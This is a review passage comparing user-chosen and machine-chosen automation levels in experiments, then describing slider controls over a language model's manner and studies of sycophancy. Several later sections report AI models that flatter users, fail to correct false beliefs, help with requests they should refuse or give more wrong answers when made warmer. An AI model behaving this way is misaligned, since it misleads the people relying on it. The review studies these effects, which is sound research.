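4. The computer answers, and the student has three seconds to overrule it.

The researchers gave 303 students a questionnaire on attentional control and picked participants from the top and bottom quarters of scorers. In the first experiment, 36 students could change level as often as they liked. Those with low attentional control spent 44% of their time at level 4 and 14% at level 1, compared with 29% and 30% for those with high attentional control. Hardly anyone used level 3.

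Thropp and colleagues found mixed evidence for their conclusion that people with weaker attentional control prefer more automation. In the experiment, the choices of people who scored low and high on attentional control did not differ significantly. They did differ significantly in the earlier screening, where low scorers wanted the computer to provide 67.5% of the help in an imaginary task and high scorers wanted 61.5%.

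In the second experiment, the researchers assigned 32 other students to level 2 or level 4 for the whole session. Sensitivity (d′, the measure used earlier for alarms) was 2.27 at level 4 and 1.77 at level 2. With a neutral threshold, someone with those sensitivities would judge about 87% and 81% of signals correctly. Students in this experiment also did better than those in the first, who had chosen their own level. Their average d′ was 2.84 for tones and 1.37 for lines, compared with 2.16 and 1.14.

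Thropp and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. Attending to the control and changing it may have been an extra task. Students may not have recognised when they needed more help. Or they may have preferred a way of working that was not the most effective.

Workload ratings give the first explanation little support. On the lines task, the average rating was 46.7 out of 100 among students who chose and about 45 among those who could not. On the tones task, the ratings were 45.5 and about 40. Both gaps are much smaller than the 13-point gap in the yoked experiment with the ten-second button. The second explanation can be only part of the answer, because students used level 4 more when they handled lines and tones together (41% of the time) than when they had one task (30%). The third fits the students' reports that they generally trusted their own decisions but found it reassuring to get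 the computer's opinion. Level 2 gives them that opinion, and it was the less accurate of the two assigned levels.

However, the comparison between the experiments is weak evidence that choosing did any harm. The researchers did not randomly decide which students could choose. Nobody in the second experiment had to work without the computer's help, while students in the first spent about a fifth of their time at level 1. The averages for the first experiment also combine students' answers before and after they learned the computer's judgement, while those for the second include only final answers. Some of the gap would therefore have appeared even if choosing made no difference.

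Even the students at level 4 did worse than the computer would have done alone. A detector that catches 90% of targets and wrongly reports 10% of other signals has a d′ of about 2.56. The students could have matched that by never overruling the computer, so their corrections must have made the results worse on balance.

The line judgements were probably the cause. Across both assigned levels, students' final answers were better than the computer's for tones and much worse for lines. When students at level 2 judged lines in the single task, their own answers had a d′ of 0.50, or about 60% correct. With the computer's answers they reached 1.20, or about 73%, but they would have scored 90% by copying those answers every time.

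A good arrangement would have been to leave the lines to the computer and use both opinions for the tones. Students in the first experiment leaned this way, using level 4 more for lines and level 2 more for tones, but they didn't go far enough. People who set alarm thresholds also moved in the right direction but too little.

### Routine work and sudden faults

How well user choice compares with a fixed level depends on which fixed level is used. In their second chemical-plant experiment, Le Blanc and colleagues compared user choice with three fixed levels. The participants were 16 employees of Idaho National Laboratory, who each spent about ten hours on the study. Before the test sessions, they had to run the plant by hand for ten minutes without a safety shutdown. They then used all four arrangements in each of four sessions.

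From time to time a customer's order changed, or a pump failed. The researchers recorded how many seconds in each minute any temperature, tank level or concentration was out of range:

| Arrangement | Minute before an order change | Minute of the changeover | Minute after it | Minute after a pump fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 10.6 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Fixed intermediate | 1.8 | 8.1 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
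| User-chosen | 0.8 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Fully automatic | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 16.7 |

In every column, the result for user choice lies between those for the fixed intermediate level and full automation. Workload followed the same order, from highest with manual control to lowest with full automation. Having a choice seems to have led people to hand over more control of the plant to the automation, with the usual result that routine performance improved but performance during failures got worse. Le Blanc and colleagues had hoped that choice would let people avoid this trade-off.

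People might have avoided some of it by choosing differently. All the faults were in the pumps that fed the mixing tanks. Someone who noticed this could have automated the rest of the plant and run the mixing tanks by hand, ready for the next fault. Each person dealt with about 32 faults over the four sessions, enough to notice the pattern, but judging by the averages, most people probably did not use this strategy.

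The best arrangement also depends on how common faults are relative to order changes. Over the three minutes around an order change, full automation saves a total of 3.9 seconds compared with user choice, but it loses 4.8 seconds after each fault. Full automation is therefore better than user choice when there are more than about 1.2 order changes per fault. The fixed intermediate level is better than user choice when there are fewer than about 0.7. User choice is best only between those two values, a range that includes the experiment's one-to-one ratio.

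Faults would be much rarer in a real plant, which favours full automation, but a single fault could do far more damage than a few seconds out of range. The exact break-even points are uncertain because only 16 people took part and their performance varied widely.

A choice also helps little if all the options work about equally well. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let people choose how much explanation an automated adviser gave them. In two studies, the first with 73 students, participants decided which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. The adviser recommended one and was right 80% of the time. At the higher setting, the screen also showed how the adviser had scored each vehicle.

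Participants picked the higher setting for 41% of missions. They chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but no more often when a mistake would take more from their bonus. The inspection-line students also reacted weakly to penalties. Being able to choose did not make participants better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. But always having the fuller explanation did not make them more accurate than never having it, so even perfect choices might not have helped much.

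### Who should make the change

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, cites a 2012 experiment by Sauer and colleagues in which 36 people ran a simulated process-control system. One group chose the level of automation themselves. For the other two groups, the system adapted the level, in response to events for one group and to the users' performance for the other. After three hours of training, everyone completed a four-hour session, partly in noise and partly in quiet.

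None of the three arrangements clearly improved performance. People who chose their own level managed the system more actively and felt more confident. The group whose level depended on performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the other two. Johnson suggests that people can experience this kind of switching as a correction. Melman and colleagues mention another possible cause, that a performance trigger may be too insensitive to offer help often.

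With about 12 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in performance. Greater confidence is also not always an advantage. If people decide whether to use the machine by comparing their trust in it with their confidence in themselves, someone who gains confidence without gaining skill will work by hand too often.

Kidwell and colleagues (2012) compared user-chosen and machine-chosen levels of automation in a simulation where one person supervised several drones. Each participant worked under both conditions. They could change the level of automation for analysing images at any time in one, and the software changed it according to their performance in the other. Ruff and Calhoun (2013) report in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* that when participants chose the level, they did slightly better on a separate change-detection task but took slightly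 longer to analyse images.

Ruff and Calhoun suggest that setting the level kept people alert to unexpected events, while managing it took up their time. This would explain both results, but the experiment did not test it directly.

Personality was strongly related to the level people chose. Highly extraverted participants picked the highest level, at which the computer acted unless they vetoed its recommendation, while less extraverted participants picked a level at which it waited for their consent. If this result holds up, people's choices partly reflect temperament, and a designer can infer little from temperament about which level would give a person the best results.

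Melman and colleagues tested a different setting, the sensitivity of a car's steering. High sensitivity turns the wheels further for the same movement of the steering wheel, which helps in tight curves but makes it harder to drive precisely on a straight road. In a simulator, 24 people drove at a constant 100 km/h past slow traffic, along a straight road and then through curves. On one drive, the car changed the sensitivity at fixed points along the route. On another, drivers changed it with a button, and an arrow on the dashboard showed which setting the car would have used. They also drove once with each sensitivity fixed throughout.

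In the curves, drivers stayed in their lane better and reported less effort when the car switched settings for them. Overall workload did not differ significantly. Most drivers chose roughly the settings the car would have chosen, but one drove all the curves at low sensitivity, and about five were slow to switch back after overtaking. Drivers switched 5.5 times on average, while the car switched three times. Showing the right setting on the dashboard did not ensure that drivers used it, since they still had to notice it and press the button while driving.

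The drivers' preferences didn't match these results. Thirteen preferred to make the changes themselves and 11 to leave them to the car. When ranking all four arrangements, 12 drivers put automatic switching first, but 10 put it third or fourth. Only four ranked their own switching that low.

The experiment also gave the machine nearly ideal conditions, because the researchers knew the road and picked the switching points beforehand. A real car would have to rely on maps and sensors and sometimes switch at the wrong moment. Melman and colleagues cite another experiment in which participants found the machine's reasons for switching confusing or inappropriate. Those participants reported a higher workload when the machine made the changes, and preferred to make them themselves.

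### Machines that ask first

A system can also suggest when to change the level of automation and leave the decision to the user. Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, tested this with 40 people who had no experience of air traffic control. They directed simulated aircraft while watching a gauge, and the computer used their performance on the gauge to estimate their workload. In one trial the computer suggested when to change the automation of the air traffic task, and in the other it imposed the change.

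During automated periods, people handled the aircraft better if the computer had suggested the automation. Clamann had expected suggestions to cause problems when the automation covered analysis or decision-making, because considering a suggestion would compete with that kind of thinking. He found no sign of this, but the 40 people were split between four types of automation and a control group with none, and about eight people per group is too few to rule it out.

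Comparing only the automated periods may also favour suggestions. People had to accept a suggestion before it took effect, so they could refuse automation at awkward moments, whereas an imposed change could come at any time. Choosing better moments may be a real benefit of asking, but a full comparison would also have to include how people performed after they refused.

Vogl and colleagues also report that aviators in the US Army experiment described earlier understood the situation better and trusted the automation more when the software suggested changes than when it made them itself. The best results came from combining suggestions with a display that explained little of the software's reasoning. Fuller explanations increased workload.

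### The case for user control

Much of the argument for letting operators choose the level is that a good rule for the machine is hard to write. Ruff and Calhoun describe software that raised the level of automation when a drone operator's performance fell. The automation tended to improve people's performance at a high level, which made the conditions for moving back down harder to meet. As a result, the software tended to keep them at a high level, where complacency is more likely. The researchers had to change the rule so that the level came down more easily. A machine-chosen level can get stuck at a high setting, as a user-chosen one can.

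Both versions of the software improved performance compared with a fixed level, but good timing may not have been the reason. In a later experiment with 24 people, the level changed according to performance for one group and according to elapsed time for the other. The groups did not differ significantly in performance. Any change of level may help people stay alert. If a timer works as well as a rule that monitors the operator, the machine's supposed ability to detect when people need help is a weak reason to let it choose the level. The evidence is limited, though, because the groups were small and the level changed more often in the performance group.

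Users may also be more likely to know the current setting if they chose it. In Ruff and Calhoun's research, people did better when two linked tasks had similar levels of automation than when one task was highly automated and the other was not. The researchers attribute this to mode errors, in which operators act on a false belief about what the automation is doing. Automatic changes add to that risk because operators have to notice them, and 15 of the 40 people in Rowan's experiment did not do so immediately. But users who can set each task separately may well choose different levels themselves.

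Operators seem to like flexible control. Nineteen drone operators gave mostly favourable ratings and comments on a prototype that let them switch between flying by hand and giving spoken commands that started a series of automated tasks. This is a good reason to develop the idea, but it does not show that they would fly missions better with it.

### What a pooled analysis can answer

Johnson combined 35 studies published between 2000 and 2025. They compared automation whose level could change during the task with fixed automation or manual control. Johnson reports the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations:

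| Outcome | Average benefit (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

At a g of 0.35, the average person with changeable automation would perform better than about 64% of people without it. Trust was also higher, with a g of about 0.40, but the trust results varied more.

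These figures support letting the level change, but they do not show whether the user or the system should change it, because Johnson counts both as the same treatment. Johnson recorded which kind of control each study used, but gives no separate estimate for user control and does not report how many of the 35 studies compared it directly with machine control. Johnson names two experiments that did, both by Sauer and colleagues.

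The entry rules required each study to have a group with fixed automation or manual control, so a study that compared only user-chosen and machine-chosen levels should not have qualified. The 2012 experiment had no such group, yet Johnson cites it as an example of a study where changing the level brought no clear gain.

Johnson recommends systems that normally make changes themselves but let the user overrule them quickly, and argues that leaving every change to the user can cancel the reduction in workload. This is plausible, and the button experiment by Bailey and colleagues supports the concern about workload. But the recommendation is based on Johnson's reading of individual studies, because the pooled figures cannot separate the two kinds of control.

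### Which conditions favour each mode

The direct comparisons give different answers partly because they set different tasks. A dash means that the published account gives no result:

| Study | Comparison | Participants | Performance | Workload | Confidence or trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thropp and colleagues | User-chosen or assigned level | 36 and 32 students | Better with an assigned level | Similar | – |
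| Le Blanc and colleagues, second experiment | User-chosen or fixed intermediate level | 16 employees | User choice better in routine work, worse after faults | Lower with user choice | – |
| Sauer and colleagues (2012) | User-chosen, event-triggered or performance-triggered | 36 people | No clear difference | Highest with the performance trigger | More self-confidence with user choice |
| Kidwell and colleagues | User-chosen or performance-triggered | – | User choice slightly better at detecting changes, slightly slower on images | – | – |
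| Melman and colleagues | Switched by driver or by car | 24 drivers | Car better in curves | No significant difference overall | – |
| Clamann | Suggested or imposed change | 40 novices | Better with suggestions while automated | – | – |
| Vogl and colleagues | Suggested or imposed change | 24 aviators | Better understanding of the situation with suggestions | Similar | More trust with suggestions |

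A fixed level makes sense when one setting is best nearly all the time and the designer can find out which. It saves users the trouble of choosing and protects them from their own misjudgements. The students who watched for lines would have done best if the computer had made those decisions. A fixed level does badly when conditions change. In the steering experiment, no single sensitivity suited both the straight road and the curves.

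Machine switching has the advantage when the right moment is easy to detect and the user is busy. For example, a car with an accurate map can prepare for a sharp curve while the driver watches the road. The advantage shrinks when the system has to infer the user's needs from a drop in performance, because such a drop can have many causes and the help comes only after the trouble has started.

People are better placed to choose when they have information the machine lacks and time to act on it. A drone operator may know that the next part of the mission will need close attention and can set the automation before it begins. User choice also suits cases where people reasonably want different things. User choice works poorly when people have to change the setting during a demanding task or can't tell which setting is working. The students who were barely better than chance at judging lines had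 little basis for deciding when to overrule the computer.

Having the machine ask before it changes the level of automation suits decisions where it can tell when a change is needed but a wrong change would be serious. The user must be able to answer, however. Vogl and colleagues cite the argument that forced changes can be vital for safety when a pilot is incapacitated or slow to respond. A system that normally asks may therefore still need permission to act by itself in an emergency.

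Practice could change some of these results. In the chemical-plant experiment, the average time out of range after a pump fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day of testing to 8.1 on the fourth, and people were still improving when the study ended. Most of the other experiments gave people a few hours of practice at most. Someone who uses the same control every day for a year may learn when to change it or may stop thinking about it, and experiments this short can't show which is more common.

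## How controls over a language model's manner work

Raising an alarm threshold makes the alarm ignore weaker signals, but a slider marked "warmth" has no such definite effect. Moving it from 4 to 7 might make a chatbot's answers much warmer, barely warmer, or warmer but also longer and more flattering. Users can set a control like this well only if its effect roughly matches its label, and the effects of current controls only partly do.

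A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer produces long lists of numbers, the model's internal activity, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. A slider can change the input text, the internal activity or the output probabilities. Developers can also train the model to respond to the slider's values.

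### Writing the number into the instructions

The simplest sliders only add text to the model's instructions. When the user moves "formality" to 2 out of 7, the software adds a line such as "formality: 2/7". This works with almost any chatbot and any attribute that has a name, but nothing defines how formal 2 out of 7 is.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, tested such instructions on 100 writing prompts and had another language model rate the results from 1 to 7. If the control worked perfectly, each step would change the rating by one point. The average change was 0.32 points, so going from the lowest to the highest setting changed the rating by about two points instead of six.

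Words such as "slightly" and "intensely" are also imprecise. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) told a model to express particular emotions at different strengths. With a plain instruction, the model conveyed the right emotion in 74.6% of its open-ended answers at medium intensity and 77.5% at high intensity. Stronger wording made the tone seem stronger but hardly changed how often the model conveyed the right emotion.

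### Training on scored responses

Developers can give the numbers a meaning by training a model on responses that already have scores. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, introduced a method with four steps:

1. Train a model to score responses. Dong and colleagues used 48,800 conversations that people had rated, and converted the ratings for seven attributes, including quality, humour and toxicity, to a scale from 0 to 9.
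2. Use this model to score responses in other collections of conversations.
3. Train a second model to produce each response when given the user's prompt and the response's scores, such as "quality:6" and "humor:9".
4. Have the second model write new responses with quality set to 9, score what it actually wrote, and train it again on those responses and scores.

The user can then supply the scores. Setting humour to 9 tells the model to write roughly like the responses that scored highest for humour, which is a more definite instruction than "very funny". But users can adjust only the attributes that the developers scored. If the funny responses in the training data were also short, turning up the humour may also make the model's responses shorter.

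*HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that the original training method also doesn't explicitly enforce a match between a response and the requested scores. It describes a later version that has the model write several responses and trains it towards those that fit the request better. In the main comparison with other chatbots, Dong and colleagues set quality and helpfulness to 9 and everything else to 0. That comparison measured how good the responses were at one setting, so it didn't test whether responses are funnier with humour set to 6 than with it set to 3.

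In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) built this kind of control into a model's initial training, with a separate input for 844 features of the upcoming text. They report that it steered their model more strongly than prompts or added directions (described below) steered comparable open models.

### Changing the next-word probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Malleable Prompting, turns a phrase in the user's prompt into a slider. For the phrase "in an enthusiastic tone", the model calculates the probability of each possible next token twice, once with the phrase in its instructions and once without. The slider sets a number, λ (lambda), that multiplies the difference:

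log p_λ(token) = log p_without(token) + λ × [log p_with(token) − log p_without(token)]

The software then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100%. Suppose that the word "exciting" has a probability of 10% without the phrase and 30% with it, while "informative" falls from 40% to 20% and all other words stay at a total of 50%. The formula gives:

| λ | "exciting" | "informative" | All other words |
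|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 7% | 33% |
| 3 | 83% | 2% | 15% |

The phrase has no effect at 0, its normal effect at 1, and an exaggerated effect at higher values. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an announcement of a campus event is a plain notice at 0, while at 3 it includes "get ready to celebrate" and "exciting workshops".

The slider has seven positions, from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.5. The phrase has its ordinary strength at 1, the third position. The middle position is 1.5, so someone who picks it as a moderate choice will get a stronger effect than they would by typing the phrase.

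In the test with 100 prompts, each step changed the rating by 0.61 points on average, almost twice as much as with written numbers. However, the test's seven levels ran from a λ of −10 to 10, so each step was about 3.3. The finished slider's whole range is smaller than one of those steps, so the 0.61 figure doesn't show how evenly the slider works. The effect also levelled off at a λ of about 3.3, so the upper steps in the test changed the rating by much less than the average.

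Results varied widely between attributes. In a second analysis with a different model as the judge, the method changed "tense" by 0.99 per step, compared with 0.10 for written numbers. But it did worse than written numbers on "warmth" (0.25 against 0.40), "friendly" (0.10 against 0.34) and "agreeable" (0.04 against 0.32). Chatbots may already be so agreeable that they have little room to become more so, a limit that Banayeeanzade and colleagues observed in the models they tested. That can't be the whole explanation, because the test also turned the attributes down.

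Using several sliders together weakened each one. The average change per step was 0.74 with one attribute, 0.71 with two and 0.43 with three.

Zhang and colleagues also asked 12 people who used chatbots daily to reproduce target texts, such as a formal and persuasive email to a manager. With Malleable Prompting, their texts met an average of 3.61 out of four criteria, compared with 3.31 when they used ordinary prompts with the same model (p = .036). The sliders may not explain the whole difference, because the interface also suggested attributes to adjust and kept a map of earlier versions. One participant had to "test the maximum first" to understand the values in between.

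### Adding a direction to the model's internal activity

The remaining method changes the numbers inside the model while it writes:

x′ = x + αv

Here x is the list of numbers at one layer, v is a direction that represents a trait, and α (alpha) is the strength the user sets. A real list contains thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If x is (2, 1), v is (0.6, 0.8) and α is 2, adding α times v to x gives (3.2, 2.6). A negative α pushes the model towards the opposite of the trait.

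Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, made sliders for the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. To find the direction for extraversion, they ran extraverted and introverted texts through a model and recorded its activity. They trained a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart, and used the direction that best separated them as v. When they adjusted one trait at a time, a higher α consistently gave a higher score for that trait.

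Adjusting several traits at once causes problems. The directions for different traits overlap, so adding one partly adds another. Each direction is also derived from the model's normal activity, so if the extraversion slider has changed that activity in an earlier layer, the neuroticism direction may no longer correspond to neuroticism in a later one.

Hoppe and colleagues solve this by finding the directions in sequence. They find the first from normal activity, then add it to the model at random strengths while they record the activity for the second. The classifier for the second trait therefore has to work whether or not the first slider is in use. They repeat this for each further trait, adding all the earlier directions. The resulting directions overlap much less.

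They tested the method by trying to raise extraversion and neuroticism and lower agreeableness. The trait scores run from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict, and usually rises as writing becomes less coherent:

| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Directions found separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
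| Directions found in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

Separate directions nearly tripled perplexity while barely changing the personality. The sequential method worked much better, but the damage came close to the limits Hoppe and colleagues had set. They restricted each slider so that perplexity would rise by less than 50% and a standard score for answer quality would fall by less than 25%. With three traits active, perplexity rose by 46% and the quality score fell by 23%.

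The highest setting at which a slider still produces coherent text also drops as more traits become active. A maximum that works for extraversion alone may produce nonsense when the user has also turned up neuroticism, so sliders with fixed end points can't keep every combination coherent.

GPT-4 produced the trait scores by rating the model's short descriptions of itself, which the model gave in response to a personality questionnaire. A model that describes itself as outgoing may not behave that way in a long conversation. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that some steering methods did well on questionnaires but poorly on tests of behaviour and writing style. Hoppe and colleagues ran no study with users.

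The strength at which answers become incoherent depends on which layers the software adds the direction to. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues added a direction to every layer at a strength of 0.55, 72.7% of answers conveyed the intended emotion and fluency was 4.5 out of 5. At 0.80, 92.4% conveyed it, but fluency fell to 2.4 and coherence to 1.7. When they changed only a few middle layers, the usable strengths ran from about 1 to 8. The raw number would mean little to a user, so developers have to convert it to a scale and choose where the scale should end.

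### When one attribute changes another

A control can change the intended attribute by the right amount and still change others. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured this in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* by asking models to rewrite texts. They used formulas to score each text's reading difficulty, formality, word variety and length on scales from 0 to 1. Each of the 2,048 requests named three attributes to change and used words such as "slightly" and "much" to indicate how far.

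Miscalibration and orthogonality measure two kinds of error. Miscalibration is how far the text falls short of or overshoots the requested change, as a share of that change. Orthogonality is the share of the text's actual movement that goes in directions the user didn't request. Suppose a user wants difficulty to rise by 0.3 and formality to stay the same, but both rise by 0.2. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. The total movement is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.28, so orthogonality is 0.2/0.28, or 0.71.

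The best model's median orthogonality was 0.718, almost the same as in this example. Its unrequested changes were typically about as large as its movement in the requested direction. Larger models came closer to the requested size of change but had nearly as many side effects. Between two sizes of Llama 3.1, for example, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.455 in the larger model. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

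Difficulty and formality were hard to control separately. When Chang and colleagues asked for harder text without mentioning formality, the model tended to make it more formal too. The model made larger errors when asked to move the two in opposite directions, such as harder but less formal, than when asked to move them together. More detailed instructions, including telling the model to change nothing else, did not solve the problem.

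Some of these side effects may be welcome. Difficult writing is often formal, and a person who asks for either quality may be happy to get both. The side effects are more of a problem when an interface has a separate slider for each quality, because correcting one can change the other, and the user may have to keep readjusting both.

Extra training helped with only part of the problem. In a simpler test that covered only difficulty and formality, Chang and colleagues rewarded a model for landing close to the requested values. Average miscalibration fell from 0.99 to 0.29, but orthogonality, which measures side effects, barely changed (0.15 before, 0.16 after). The untrained model had copied 13% of the texts unchanged, which avoids side effects but ignores the request.

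### Sliders drawn from the model's own variation

All these methods require someone to name an attribute beforehand. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) describes a writing tool that finds attributes by itself. The tool has a model write 30 drafts for the user's prompt and records the model's average internal activity for each. A statistical method called principal component analysis then finds the directions in which this activity varies most between drafts. The tool keeps up to three directions, and a second language model names each one by comparing drafts from its opposite ends. For an urgent message about a software crash, the resulting sliders were "Urgency", "Formality" and "Directness".

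Moving a slider adds its direction to the model's activity, as with the personality sliders. Each slider comes with sample text from both ends, so users may not need to test the maximum first. A comparison view marks the words that changed, and users can add a slider if the one they want is missing.

Mallavarapu and Gu had 16 people revise five drafts with the sliders and five with written prompts, using the same model:

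| Measure | Written prompts | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Workload (median, 1–7) | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Average time per task | 5.72 minutes | 3.22 minutes |
| Own rating of success (median, 1–7) | 6 | 6 |
| Felt more in control with this method | 7 people | 9 people |
| Would rather use it for their own writing | 8 people | 8 people |

Both of Mallavarapu and Gu's conditions required people to steer the text, so the result shows that sliders are an easier way to choose than written prompts, but not that choosing takes no effort. This is consistent with the experiment by Bailey and colleagues, in which people with a button to control the automation reported a higher workload than people who received the same help without having to choose anything.

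The sliders also showed people options they might have missed. All 16 participants said they wanted to adjust the attributes offered, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. However, nobody independently judged the finished texts, so working faster could have made them worse without the writers noticing.

Participants were less sure that the sliders changed only what their labels described. The median rating was 4.5 out of 7, not reliably above the neutral midpoint. Most used the comparison view to check this.

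### What users can and cannot see

A user can see at once whether a reply is shorter, more cheerful or more formal, and whether it has become seriously incoherent. If the slider has gone too far, the user can move it back. A change in manner can also affect accuracy, which is much harder to judge from the text.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that steering a model towards either joy or anger made it less likely to correct false information in a question. Steering it towards joy also made it more likely to help with requests it should have refused, and steering it towards agreeableness made it agree with stereotypes more often. A user would not learn of any of these effects from a slider labelled "joy" or "agreeableness".

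People who ask a question based on a false belief usually don't know the belief is false. If the chatbot goes along with it, the reply looks normal to them, and a friendly tone may make it more convincing. They may never find out that the chatbot failed to correct them, just as they may never find out that an alarm missed something. But they see the tone of every reply, so they learn mostly about tone from using the slider.

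Changing a model's personality does not always make it less accurate. A model steered with Hoppe and colleagues' three-trait profile scored 0.32 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the same as the unsteered model. But that profile made the model less agreeable, so the result is little evidence of how making a model more agreeable would affect its accuracy.

The tools for inspecting a slider's effects are better at showing changes in style than changes in content. Malleable Prompting can highlight the words that a slider made more or less likely, but it can't highlight a correction that the model never wrote. DimSteer's comparison view could show that a correction had disappeared if the original draft contained it, but the user would still have to notice the loss among the other changes and realise that it affected more than tone.

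## What users choose when they can pick a model's manner

People who try several chatbots tend to prefer the one that agrees with them, and they often don't notice when its agreement misleads them. Their ratings mostly reflect how the conversation felt.

The automation experiments suggest three predictions about controls over a chatbot's manner. Most users will stay near the default, much as operators rarely changed the level of automation they had settled on. Users will respond only to effects they can see, like alarm users who hear every false alarm but may never learn of a miss. Their satisfaction will be a poor guide to their results, as it was for people who liked picking their own forecasting model but made slightly less accurate forecasts.

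Most of the relevant research is about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should not. Users can raise or lower it, sometimes without meaning to, by asking for more or less warmth or agreement.

### Choosing among three assistants

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a choice of manners. In the last of its five studies, 500 Americans each described a personal situation they wanted advice on, then discussed it with three chatbots labelled only A, B and C. One supported the user's views, one stayed impartial, and one questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments. All three ran on the same model with the same instructions about tone and format.

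When asked which chatbot they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% of people chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The result did not depend on the topic or on which chatbot people tried first. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than others to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

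Participants tried each chatbot before choosing, but they exchanged only three messages with each. They were asked which one they wanted to continue talking to, which may favour pleasant company. They might have chosen differently if asked which one they would consult before leaving a job or a marriage. Also, 45% of participants chose one of the two less popular chatbots, so no single manner would have suited nearly everyone.

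Users also could not choose an ordinary chatbot. Language models tend to agree with users by default, so Ibrahim and colleagues made the neutral version by adding a step that removed validating language from its replies. An unmodified chatbot would probably have fallen between the neutral and sycophantic versions, and might have been more popular than either.

### Why users might stay near the default

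Other experiments suggest that people like roughly the amount of agreement that chatbots already provide. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed three policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. One version had no extra instructions, one put accuracy ahead of agreement, one was mildly sycophantic, and one was strongly sycophantic. People gave the accuracy-first version the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. They rated the unmodified model about as highly as the two sycophantic versions.

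In a larger experiment, people liked a chatbot less when it was more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest or share money. For some decisions, participants first talked to an ordinary chatbot or to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation users like best.

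A British trial found a similar peak for a related quality, how strongly a model tries to form a relationship with its user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied behaviours such as joking, disclosing "personal" details and claiming to have feelings by adding a direction to the model's internal activity at five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (intensely social). People liked the model best at 0.5. Kirk and colleagues also placed 100 existing models on this scale, and the typical 2025 model scored 0.28.

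Many users might keep the default because they like it rather than out of inertia, but that would not make it a good setting by other standards. Developers train models partly on users' ratings of single replies, so the default already reflects what pleased earlier users and is likely to please new ones too.

None of these experiments directly tests whether users stay near the default. In the three-way choice, people had to pick an option, and in the others the researchers picked for them. The test suggested earlier for automation levels would also work here, with new users randomly assigned to start on a warm or a dry setting.

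Some users may also give up because changing the setting has little effect. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) interviewed 24 students about their everyday use of chatbots. One had written custom instructions telling ChatGPT to be direct and to put honesty before validation, but said it kept validating. Two others asked chatbots for alternatives or for the downsides of their own ideas. That takes more effort than changing a setting once, but it gives the user something to check.

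### The hidden effect of warmth on accuracy

Training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this with five models in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, rewrote them to sound warmer while keeping the same content, and trained each model on the rewritten replies. They compared the warm and original models on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

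The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average, or about five more wrong answers a week for someone who asks ten such questions a day. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on general knowledge.

The errors were most common when users might most want a kind reply. When a user's message expressed sadness, the gap in error rates between the warm and original models was nearly 12 points, compared with about 7 for the same questions without the sadness. When the user stated a false belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that it was probably London, the gap was 11 points.

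Several checks suggest that warmth itself was responsible:

- The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test. Training had therefore not damaged their abilities in general.
- Two models trained on the same conversations in a cold style ranged from 3 points more errors than the originals to 13 points fewer.
- The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length barely changed the result.

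Many personality settings work by adding written instructions, so the test most relevant to users is the one where the researchers simply told two of the models to be warm. Errors also increased in this test, but the increase was smaller and less consistent. When the user stated a false belief, errors rose by up to 14 points for one model and 12 for the other.

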